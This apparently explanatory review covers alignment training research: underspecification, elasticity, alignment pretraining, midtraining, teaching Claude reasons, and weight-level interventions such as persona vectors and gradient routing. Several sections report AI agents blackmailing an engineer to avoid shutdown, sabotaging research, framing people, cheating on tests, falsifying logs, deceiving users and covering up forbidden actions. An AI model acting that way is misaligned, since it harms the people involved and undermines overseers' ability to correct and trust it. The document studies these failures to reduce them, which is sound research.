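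Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, objects that this correction depends on somebody noticing the problem. He expects that changing the reward when developers see an agent misbehave will keep working for visible failures. He regarded the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, as a minor training fault that companies could fix without new ideas. He is concerned about much more capable systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. A reward based only on outward results does not penalise a tutor for cheating that nobody will find out about, and if cheating raises marks, that tutor gets more reward than one that never cheats. User feedback is also a human judgement, and a capable learner could improve it by flattering or deceiving the user.

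The recent evidence fits both parts of Byrnes's argument. Low cheating rates in the newest models suggest that developers can train away much of the cheating they can detect. In Google's accidental run, the pressure made cheating harder for the monitor to detect but didn't remove it. But neither result involves a system that could mislead its users for long or stop them from changing the reward, which is the case Byrnes worries about most. Silver and Sutton could reply that users get many chances to correct a system that keeps learning from them. Byrnes accepts that continued learning makes unfamiliar situations familiar, except when an action can't be undone or the system deliberately avoids the situation.

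Byrnes would look for a reward in the instincts that make people care about one another, such as compassion and the wish to be liked. He calls this a promising subject for research but does not claim to have a plan. A group of AI systems could hack a reward based on the wish to be liked by admiring one another. People have the same instinct and mostly do not do this, but Byrnes says he can't yet confidently explain why.

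## Why lessons taught in training may not last or carry over

Even an error-free reward covers only the situations that come up in training. A model can earn the full reward in all of them and still do something unexpected in a new one. It can also lose what it learned when developers later train it on something else. Both problems depend heavily on what the model had learned before the lesson began.

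### Many solutions fit the same lessons

Researchers call a training problem underspecified when several policies fit the data equally well but behave differently in other situations, as with the trading ships. Which policy the algorithm learns then depends on its own tendencies, which come from factors such as its starting weights and how it updates them.

Suppose a small model scores how strongly an assistant should refuse a request:

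score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Here x₁ is 1 if the request would cause harm, and x₂ is 1 if it contains an alarming word such as "poison". Otherwise each is 0. The score should be 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. In the training data, every harmful request happens to contain an alarming word and no harmless request does. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore fit the data perfectly.

On a harmful request, the squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and its slope with respect to each weight is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1). Gradient descent therefore always changes the two weights by the same amount, so any difference between them at the start of training remains at the end.

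| Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Weights after training | Score for a harmful request in mild words | Score for a harmless request with an alarming word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

All three models end with a loss of zero. The last one would refuse to tell a dog owner how to store rat poison safely, and would help with a harmful request that was phrased mildly. Adding one harmful request that contains no alarming word to the training data would leave w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 as the only perfect fit.

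When fine-tuning examples are consistent with more than one behavior, a language model's tendencies from pretraining may determine which one it learns, as the starting weights do in the table.

Anthropic seems to have run into this with its Claude 4 models. The company tested AI agents, which use tools and act on their own, in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent with access to a company's email learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude's failures mainly to a gap in its training. Nearly all of the data meant to make Claude 4 behave well was ordinary chats without tool use. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it didn't cover how an agent should behave.

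The team had also considered whether some part of the training was accidentally rewarding bad behaviour. That seemed less likely, because further reinforcement learning made the models behave better. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, although the rate was still quite high when it was called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way AI characters behave in fiction. The name test shows that good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character, but not that the bad behaviour came from fiction rather than other writing about AI.

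### Elasticity

In the Claude 4 case, a tendency from pretraining filled a gap that the later lessons had left. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that models tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour even where they have learned the later lessons. It calls this elasticity and divides it into resistance, a tendency to keep the pretrained behaviour, and rebound, a tendency to return to it faster the further models have moved away.

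The theory treats a language model as a compression program. A token the model predicts with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so better predictions make shorter files. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length. For text made only of 0s and 1s, a model that gives each correct digit a probability of 50% has a rate of 1, and one that gives it 80% has a rate of 0.32. A lower rate means a lower training loss, so the rate shows how well the model fits a dataset.

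Ji and colleagues picture each dataset as a tree of such digits, in which every branch has a probability. A model can capture only the top d layers, and a larger model captures more of them. When it trains on several datasets together, the probability it learns for each branch is the average across the datasets, weighted by their size. Its compression rate on dataset i is then of the order of

−(1/d) Σ pᵢ log p,

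where pᵢ is a branch's probability in that dataset and p is its probability in the combined data. To compare datasets, they normalise the rate by subtracting it from log M, where M is the number of endpoints in the dataset's tree.

The theorem concerns a large dataset D₁, such as pretraining text, a much smaller dataset D₂, such as alignment examples, and an even smaller new dataset D₃. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the normalised rates on the first two, k is the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l is the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂, then

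dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl).

The symbol Θ means "equal up to constant factors". If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, a little new data worsens the fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as it worsens the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues treat a rise in γ as a worse fit in all their conclusions, although their formula for γ, as printed, would make a rise an improvement.

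A model that only counts examples helps show why dataset size could matter so much. Suppose it has seen 100,000 examples in which one kind of question gets answer A, and 1,000 in which another kind gets answer B. It then sees 10 contrary examples of each kind. The probability of A falls from 100% to 99.99%, and the probability of B falls from 100% to 99.0%. Storing an A now takes 0.00014 extra bits and storing a B takes 0.014, about 100 times as many. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and the stiffer one stretches less.

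The result assumes that the datasets are distinct and independent, and that the probabilities in each follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory. The theorem also assumes that the model trains on all the data at once, but developers train in stages, and the order of those stages may matter as much as the amount of data.

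### The experiments on elasticity

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by fine-tuning a pretrained model on a dataset in three equal parts and saving a checkpoint after each part. They collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, which moves the model forward, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, which moves it back. They did this with three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and three datasets.

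The loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. Between the first two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, it was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. Some gaps were tiny, the smallest being 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two losses were also measured on different texts, and an earlier checkpoint's answers may just be easier to predict. If so, the lower loss would not show that the model tends to return to its earlier behavior.

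Ji and colleagues tested rebound by training models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on a smaller number of negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews wrote the most positive text at first, but they also lost that tendency fastest. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a return to near the model's pretrained behaviour. The same pattern appeared in a second task. They also compared three model sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and three pretraining checkpoints, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. The early drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

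### Whether later work supports elasticity

Later researchers have seen the same kind of reversal but explain it differently. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, define an alignment score S, the average probability that the model gives an answer a judge would accept. They then work out how one fine-tuning step changes S. Part of the change comes from the new training data, and they call this the driving force. The rest, the rebound force, comes from the model's own current behaviour. In the simplest version of their formula, the rebound force is

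−S × c₊ + (1 − S) × c₋,

where c₊ measures how concentrated the model's acceptable answers are on a few options, and c₋ does the same for its unacceptable ones. Each is a sum of squared probabilities, so it is 0.25 for four equally likely answers and 1 for a single stock answer.

This force exists because each update makes the training example more likely and the answers the model would otherwise have written less likely. If the model nearly always behaves well, most of the answers that become less likely are good ones. With both concentrations at 0.25 and S at 0.9, the force is −0.2. If all the good answers are the same stock reply, so that c₊ is 1, the force is about −0.88. The formula predicts that a lesson learned from varied examples will be harder to reverse, and the experiments by Huang and colleagues were consistent with this.

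The formula contains no term for pretraining. At S = 0.1, with both concentrations at 0.25, the force is +0.2, so a model that usually behaves badly tends to move back towards behaving well. A pull towards pretraining would explain movement in only one direction. Huang and colleagues' result therefore supports the observation that strongly trained behaviour can reverse quickly, but weakens the case that the size of the pretraining data is the reason. Their derivation assumes, among other things, that updates are small and that learning from one example affects others in a fairly stable pattern.

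They also found that a lesson can leave a trace after its visible effect has faded. When they repeated the original training, the models relearned the behaviour faster than they had first learned it. This happened in experiments on safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment, where training a model on bad examples of one narrow kind makes it behave badly more widely. If a behaviour disappears after further training, a developer may therefore need less data to restore it than to teach it from the beginning.

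Other researchers have adopted the original theory. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), for example, extends elasticity from whole datasets to individual training examples.

### Teaching the lesson before post-training

If early training has such a strong influence, developers could put their lessons there. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Ordinary web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model might learn from this text that AIs usually behave this way and do the same, which the researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

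They trained four versions on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary data, and another used data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions with two possible answers each. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the AI's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503, which came from textbooks on AI safety, had no matching documents.

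| Version, before post-training | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to questions without matching documents. Those questions had the same two-answer format and similar themes, so they are only a modest test of generalisation.

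Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, some of them about safety. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version with ordinary data. The version with bad examples also did better than the one with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

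However, average scores on seven ability benchmarks fell by 2–4 percentage points, and the good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment. The researchers trained each version only once because a run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance.

The timing results do not fit easily with a theory based only on the amount of data. Before post-training, adding 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of training changed the models more than spreading about 5.5 billion tokens over the whole run. After post-training, the models that saw good examples throughout did slightly better, with 13.2% bad choices against 15.2%. Early lessons may last a little better, but adding a tenth of the documents at the end produced almost the same result.

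### OpenAI's midtraining experiment

Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning for reasoning, and their models were too weak to work as agents. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment that added both. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and made three versions:

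- One trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs behaving well, about 340 million tokens.
- One trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving badly, also about 340 million tokens.
- One skipped this stage.

All three then received the same reasoning training, which was fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide or strengthen the effect of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on science and programming tests.

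Of the three versions, the one with good examples did best on Tice and colleagues' questions and the one with bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three versions behaved better on these questions than Tice and colleagues' models had, which left less room for improvement.

The researchers then ran seven chat tests, including tests of obedience to OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations, and concern for people's long-term well-being. The version with good examples and the version with bad examples scored about the same on five tests. The one with good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one with bad examples did better on the well-being test. Both scored at least as well as the version without documents on every test.

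This pattern suggests that reading about the subject helped, whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly. OpenAI attributes this to the documents making questions of good AI behaviour more prominent to the model. Without the version trained on bad examples, the higher chat scores would have looked like evidence that the good examples taught the model to behave well.

Even that general benefit disappeared on agent tasks, where the three versions did not differ significantly on average. Some of these tests measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and others used impossible programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The version with good examples did best on tests of colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on one that involved checking long documents.

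Nearly all the chat scores improved during reinforcement learning, although that training contained no lessons about safety. OpenAI concludes that further reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the documents did. It calls the results preliminary and says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that documents introduced earlier in pretraining might have a more lasting effect.

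### Reasons that carry over

Two months later, Kutasov and colleagues reported much better results from teaching Claude the reasons for good behaviour. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of it.

They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios very similar to the tests, in which an agent has a goal and an unethical way to reach it. They trained another version on chats in which a user facing a dilemma asks for advice and the model takes no action itself. The percentages below are averages over three tests, in which an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

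| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning added | about 29 million | 3% |
| More near-copies with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of an agent doing the right thing in almost the same situation had only a small effect. To add reasoning, the team told the model that wrote the examples to think carefully about ethics, then removed that instruction before training. The resulting answers explained why the agent turned down the unethical option, which the earlier answers had often just ignored.

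The advice data matched the best result with 1/28 as many tokens, but changing the situation was not enough. Claude first answered each dilemma, then rewrote its answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the advice data reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 19%. The quality of the answers therefore mattered more than whether the examples resembled the test.

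The methods differed most in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had used near-copies to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, a publicly released model, and this made the test a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

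Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models, which have had no post-training, on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, then gave them a short round of ordinary chat training. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the table because it counts blackmail alone and comes from a model with much less post-training.

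Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They narrated the AI character's reasons and showed it staying calm, dealing with self-criticism and setting limits. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether those details matter or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work.

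A model can recite a set of principles without following them, as happened with the trading-ship charter. In the Claude experiments, models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had learned more than the words. But the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, still answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own.

To see whether the lessons lasted, the team trained four versions of a smaller Claude model further with reinforcement learning. One had received only general fine-tuning, and the other three had also trained on constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage over the first throughout, and the team found that the early lessons made the later training more effective. However, the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents.

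More varied training tasks also helped. Most of the reinforcement learning tasks were plain chats in which a user made a harmful request. The team added more complicated background instructions and descriptions of tools that the model had no reason to use. Behaviour in the agent dilemmas then improved faster, by a small but significant amount. The earlier example with alarming words suggests a reason. If harmful requests always come in plain chats, a model that refuses harm only in plain chats fits the data as well as one that refuses it everywhere. Adding tools, even unused ones, means that the requests no longer always come in plain chats.

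Despite these successes, alignment training "often generalizes poorly", according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for another Anthropic team. Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in a narrow range of situations. The update also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues picked their best methods after trying many variants, so their results show what careful training can achieve. Lindsey's assessment may be closer to what developers should expect from a typical attempt.

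### Why the studies disagree

The three main studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | About the size of o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku models |
| Documents | AIs making good or bad choices in high-stakes scenarios | A selection of the same documents | Anthropic's constitution and stories about admirable AIs |
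| Later training | Chat and preference training, including safety | Reasoning training without safety | Chat training, then rewards for harmless behaviour |
| Main tests | Questions with two answers | The same questions, chats and agent tasks | Agent dilemmas and automated audits |
| Effect of good examples | Large, and lasted through post-training | Small on the questions, absent on agent tasks | Large, and lasted through post-training |

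Some of the conflict comes from the choice of tests. Tice and colleagues and OpenAI both found an effect on the two-answer questions, but only OpenAI also tested chats and agent tasks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results agree on blackmail, the only scenario both tested. There, OpenAI's version with good examples did better than the one with bad examples, and both did substantially better than the version without documents. Many of the tests where OpenAI found no effect involved cheating on programming problems or breaking rules in secret. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it.

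The later training is another plausible cause. OpenAI's models went through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which did not reinforce what the documents taught, while Claude's later training rewarded harmless behaviour. The effect of an early lesson can depend heavily on what comes afterwards, as it did with the trading-ship charter.

The content of the documents may matter as well. Anthropic's described one character with a consistent set of principles, and the chat training then taught the model to play that character. Tice and colleagues' documents described many unrelated AIs, and OpenAI's training had no comparable step to connect the AIs in the documents with the model itself. The reasons given in Anthropic's documents don't account for the difference on their own, because Tice and colleagues' documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

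The number of tokens looks like a weaker explanation. OpenAI used 340 million, not far below the 500 million in Tice and colleagues' late version. Anthropic's stories had an effect with 14 million. Larger models might need more tokens, but none of the three studies varied model size and document count together.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from models recognising a test. OpenAI warns that documents full of AI safety scenarios could make a model better at noticing when it is being evaluated, and the model might then behave well only at those times. Claude was pretrained too early to know the published blackmail scenario, but a model could still notice that a situation looks artificial.

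An experiment with four runs of the same model could separate the effect of the documents from that of the later training. Two runs would use Tice and colleagues' documents and two would use Anthropic's. In each pair, one run would then receive only reasoning training, and the other would also receive safety training. If both sets of documents lost their effect without safety training, the later training would be the likely cause. If only Tice and colleagues' documents lost their effect, the content of the lesson would matter more.

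## Shaping the network itself

Documents, examples and rewards all act on a network through the loss, and nobody chooses which weights store what it learns. People can act on the network more directly by choosing its architecture or by changing its internal activity during training, but they cannot work out the right weights for a large model and set them by hand.

### Why nobody can correct the weights by hand

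A neural network has no single number to correct, as an accountant might correct a wrong tax rate in a spreadsheet, because it stores many things in the same numbers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition, in which a network can represent far more features than it has neurons, the units that make up each layer, by mixing several features in each neuron. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated concepts.

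Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. "Cat" is the activity (1, 0), "car" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "piano" is (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer detects a concept by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adding the results, which gives 1 for the right concept and −0.5 for the others. If an engineer silences the first neuron to delete "cat", the signal for "cat" falls to 0, but the signals for "car" and "piano" also fall, from 1 to 0.75. In a large network, an edit like this could disturb thousands of features that nobody has listed.

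A network can also implement one skill in several places. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered correctly in all three trials, but it was wrong in all three with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They conclude that the model used different mechanisms for the two sums, so repairing one would not have repaired the other. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but correct answers don't show whether the mechanisms had merged.

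### Whether the opacity was avoidable

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that humans have no hope of aligning giant matrices of inscrutable numbers, such as the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3. Steven Byrnes found the remark confusing because he doubts that any other design would have been readable.

Byrnes asks where a capable AI would store a fact such as "tyres are usually black". If programmers write such facts into the code, it becomes too long for anyone to understand, because it must also cover exceptions such as tyres that aren't black and black tyres covered in mud. If they don't, the code must define a learning algorithm that discovers the facts. That algorithm may be short and clear, but GPT-3's was too, and the model it produced is still hard to understand. Changing the model's format wouldn't help much, since a diagram with 175 billion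 arrows between numbered, unnamed points is no easier to read than a matrix. A far smaller model wouldn't work either, because an average adult knows about 20,000 words, and 175,000 parameters would leave fewer than nine for each.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that engineers make complex things secure by restricting how they build them. Someone who writes a program in a clean formal language can often prove important facts about it, but proving the same facts about a finished program of unknown origin can be nearly impossible. A better learning method might have stored each concept in a known kind of structure, so that people could inspect any one of a billion concepts even if they never read them all.

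Others would accept an unreadable store of knowledge as long as the system's goals were separate and readable. But a goal such as "keep people safe" has to refer to the system's own concepts of people and safety, which are in the unreadable part. Language models also learn knowledge and decision-making together in one network.

Byrnes argues convincingly that a model that knows a great deal has to be large, because it has to store all that knowledge. The argument gives less reason to think the knowledge had to be so disorganised. But a readable alternative is still mostly a hope, because nobody has built one that performs as well as a large neural network.

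### Architecture as human input

Developers already restrict what a network can learn when they choose its architecture. The clearest example is convolution, which Sutton acknowledged as built-in knowledge in modern vision networks.

The table gives the number of weights in one layer under three designs, excluding the constant added to each output. The layer takes a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, and checks every position for 64 kinds of small pattern, so it has 3,072 inputs and 65,536 outputs.

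| Design | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every output uses the whole image | 3,072 × 65,536 | 201,326,592 |
| Each output uses only a 3 × 3 patch | 27 × 65,536 | 1,769,472 |
| All positions share the same 64 detectors | 27 × 64 | 1,728 |

Convolution is the design in the last row. Sharing the detectors across all 1,024 positions divides the number of weights by 1,024, but the network can no longer have a separate rule for the top left corner. In return, each picture provides up to 1,024 places to learn the same detector.

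Whether sharing weights helps depends on the amount of data. Suppose the ideal value of a weight varies by about 0.1 from one position to another, and a single picture gives an estimate at each position with a typical error of 1. After n pictures, a separate weight for each position has an average squared error of 1/n. A shared weight has an average squared error of 0.01 + 1/(1,024n), where the 0.01 comes from treating all positions alike. Sharing therefore gives about a tenth of the squared error with 10 pictures (0.010 against 0.100), the same with about 100, and about 100 times as much with 10,000 (0.0100 against 0.0001).

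If position makes no difference, the 0.01 disappears and sharing never hurts, though its advantage eventually becomes too small to notice. Vision transformers, which assume much less about position, have roughly followed this pattern. They did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, and matched or overtook them when trained on hundreds of millions.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

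Choosing an architecture still leaves most of the network's internal organisation open. Kumar and colleagues show this with networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from its own small network, which took a pixel's position and returned its colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the program made the next set by altering the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons. Visitors had no set target and followed whatever looked interesting, and one line of pictures led to a skull.

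Kumar and colleagues converted the network that draws the skull into ordinary layers. They then gave a second network the same layout with random weights and used gradient descent to train it to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. Every neuron produces a value for each pixel, so the researchers could display each neuron's activity as a picture and compare what happens inside the two networks.

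In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetrical only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. When the researchers changed one weight at a time, some changes to the evolved network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changes to the trained network only distorted the picture. They call the evolved organisation unified and factored, because it represents each regularity once and keeps different features separate, and they call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled.

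Their main explanation is the order of learning. Picbreeder's visitors found symmetrical shapes long before anyone found a skull, so later changes built on existing symmetry. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture. In an older experiment, the evolutionary algorithm ran without human visitors and used fixed Picbreeder images as targets. It produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that searching without a target mattered more than using evolution.

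It's much less clear that large models have the same problem. Each of these networks learned a single picture, whereas a language model is trained on many examples of the same regularity in different forms. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on enough different skulls might produce a unified representation. Their evidence from large models is mostly indirect, such as the failed sums, though they also cite research that found Claude adds 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates. Human selection would also be hard to repeat with a language model, because nobody can see everything it does at a glance, as a visitor could with a Picbreeder network.

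Two follow-ups give the idea some support. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks to open and close the skull's mouth, using only part of the picture. After 30 rounds, the evolved network still drew the rest of the skull well, while networks trained by gradient descent had damaged it. The advantage disappeared when the change was an X painted across one side, which did not fit the evolved network's structure. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks also made them forget more, which is discouraging for large models if it holds at that scale.

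In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues tried to get orderly representations without human breeders. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activity, and added a penalty for poor reconstruction. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. With this penalty, a small transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about one-twelfth as many steps as with a standard penalty on large weights. The comparison counts only the transformer's steps, not the computation the second network needs. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote both this paper and the original one, so other groups still need to test the idea.

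### Moving the representations by hand

*Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geißler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) let people rearrange a network's representations directly. The 14 participants saw a flat map with one dot per example, coloured by class. At four points in training, they could drag single dots or whole classes. The program turned the new arrangement into an extra loss based on the centres, spread and separation of the classes, and gave it the same weight as the ordinary classification loss.

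The best participant's image classifier reached 87.3% accuracy, 1.6 percentage points above ordinary training. The best result for recognising physical activities from wearable sensors was 75%, a gain of 2.2 points. Even the worst participants beat ordinary training. Some participants said the network felt less like a black box, but others couldn't tell whether their changes had any effect.

The participants' knowledge may have contributed little to these gains. Some pulled similar classes apart and others pushed them together, yet all did better than the baseline. A program that moved each dot towards the centre of its class might have done as well, but the study did not test this. Participants also saw the accuracy on the validation data during the session, and the researchers used the same data for the final scores, so an evaluation on held-out data would be more convincing.

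### Supplying an unwanted trait during training

A flat map hides most of what a representation contains. Other methods work with directions in the full space of a layer's activity. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions linked to traits such as flattery or malice. Adding one during fine-tuning can stop a model from learning the trait, which sounds backwards. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure:

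1. Prompt the model to answer questions with the trait and with its opposite, and keep the answers that a judge model accepts.
2. Average the model's internal activity over each set of answers. The difference between the averages is the persona vector v.
3. During fine-tuning, replace the activity h at one layer with h + εv, where ε sets the strength.
4. Remove the addition when training ends.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual explanation that the model no longer needs to shift in that direction to fit the data. In a simple version, the trait level in the model's answers is w + s, where w comes from the weights and s from the added vector. If the training data show a trait level of 1, the loss is (w + s − 1)². Training starts at w = 0.

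| Added during training (s) | Loss at the start | Slope for w at the start | Trait after removing the addition (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | +2 | −1 |

The weights have nothing to learn from the data when s = 1, but when s = 2 the answers show too much of the trait, so training pushes the weights away from it. Grant and colleagues measured this kind of reversal in all their settings, which covered six traits on one model and malice on three others. Removing that part of the training signal weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it, so the example captures only part of the mechanism.

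They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on malicious answers written entirely in capitals. Without the vector, the model scored 91.9 out of 100 for malice, and 99.4% of its text was in capitals. With the vector at a strength of 2, malice fell to 37.5, but capitals also fell to 50.8%. Stronger settings removed nearly all the malice but also blocked the harmless habit of writing in capitals. The method could also reduce existing malice. When a model already trained on the most malicious data was trained further, its score was 61 points lower with the vector than without it. A random vector of the same size gave almost no protection.

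Ordinary ability tests can miss the side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for flattery and for making things up on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Within each series of steering strengths, scores on a broad knowledge test varied by no more than 2.1 points. But on the largest model, the vector for making things up cut compliance with one set of harmful requests from 91.2% to 6.3%, while the trait itself remained at 70%. The flattery vector had smaller effects that differed between tests. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised compliance with the same requests from 8.2% to 11.9%.

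The fine-tuning data had made the models far more willing to help with harmful requests, and much of the large drop may have come from undoing that damage. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small changes could be noise. Still, a developer who checked only knowledge and fluency would have missed even the large drop.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, another method from 2025, works the opposite way. It removes an unwanted concept from the model's activity during training, so the model can't use that concept to fit the data. If u is a direction of length 1 linked to the concept, the method replaces the activity h with

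h − (h · u)u.

For example, if u is (1, 0) and the activity is (3, 4), the result is (0, 4). The method applies the same projection to the gradients. It can remove several directions at once, but someone has to identify them first, and a concept may have traces in directions nobody has found. The data still push the model to reproduce the unwanted behaviour, so the model may learn it through those traces.

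*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods, including concept ablation and adding a persona vector, in nine setups with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The training data in each setup contained a trait to keep and a trait to avoid. On average, concept ablation did worse than adding a persona vector at keeping the one while avoiding the other. The margins of error were wide and results varied greatly between setups, so this ranking could change.

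Riché and colleagues train a small add-on to produce the unwanted trait, attach it to the model during fine-tuning, and then discard it. In one setup, the training data consisted of French answers written in a cipher. The models learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although they never saw an unencoded French word in that training. A common alternative, asking for the cipher in a prompt during training, did not work because the model couldn't yet write in it. But the version of the add-on that suppressed unwanted traits most strongly also kept less of the wanted ones.

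### Confining what a model learns to chosen parameters

Developers can decide in advance where a network will store a concept, instead of looking for the concept's direction. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking parts of each training update. In outline, the developer reserves some neurons for a topic such as virology. Examples labelled as virology update only those neurons, and other examples update the rest of the network. After training, the developer deletes the reserved neurons, which removes much of the model's knowledge of virology.

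People never label every example of a topic, so removing the labelled examples from the training data would leave some behind. Cloud and colleagues found that routing also captures related material that nobody labelled, an effect they call absorption. When they routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's activity, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became linked to that position too. Once the reserved neurons help to predict a topic, they reduce the error on unlabelled examples of it, so training puts less pressure on the other neurons to learn it.

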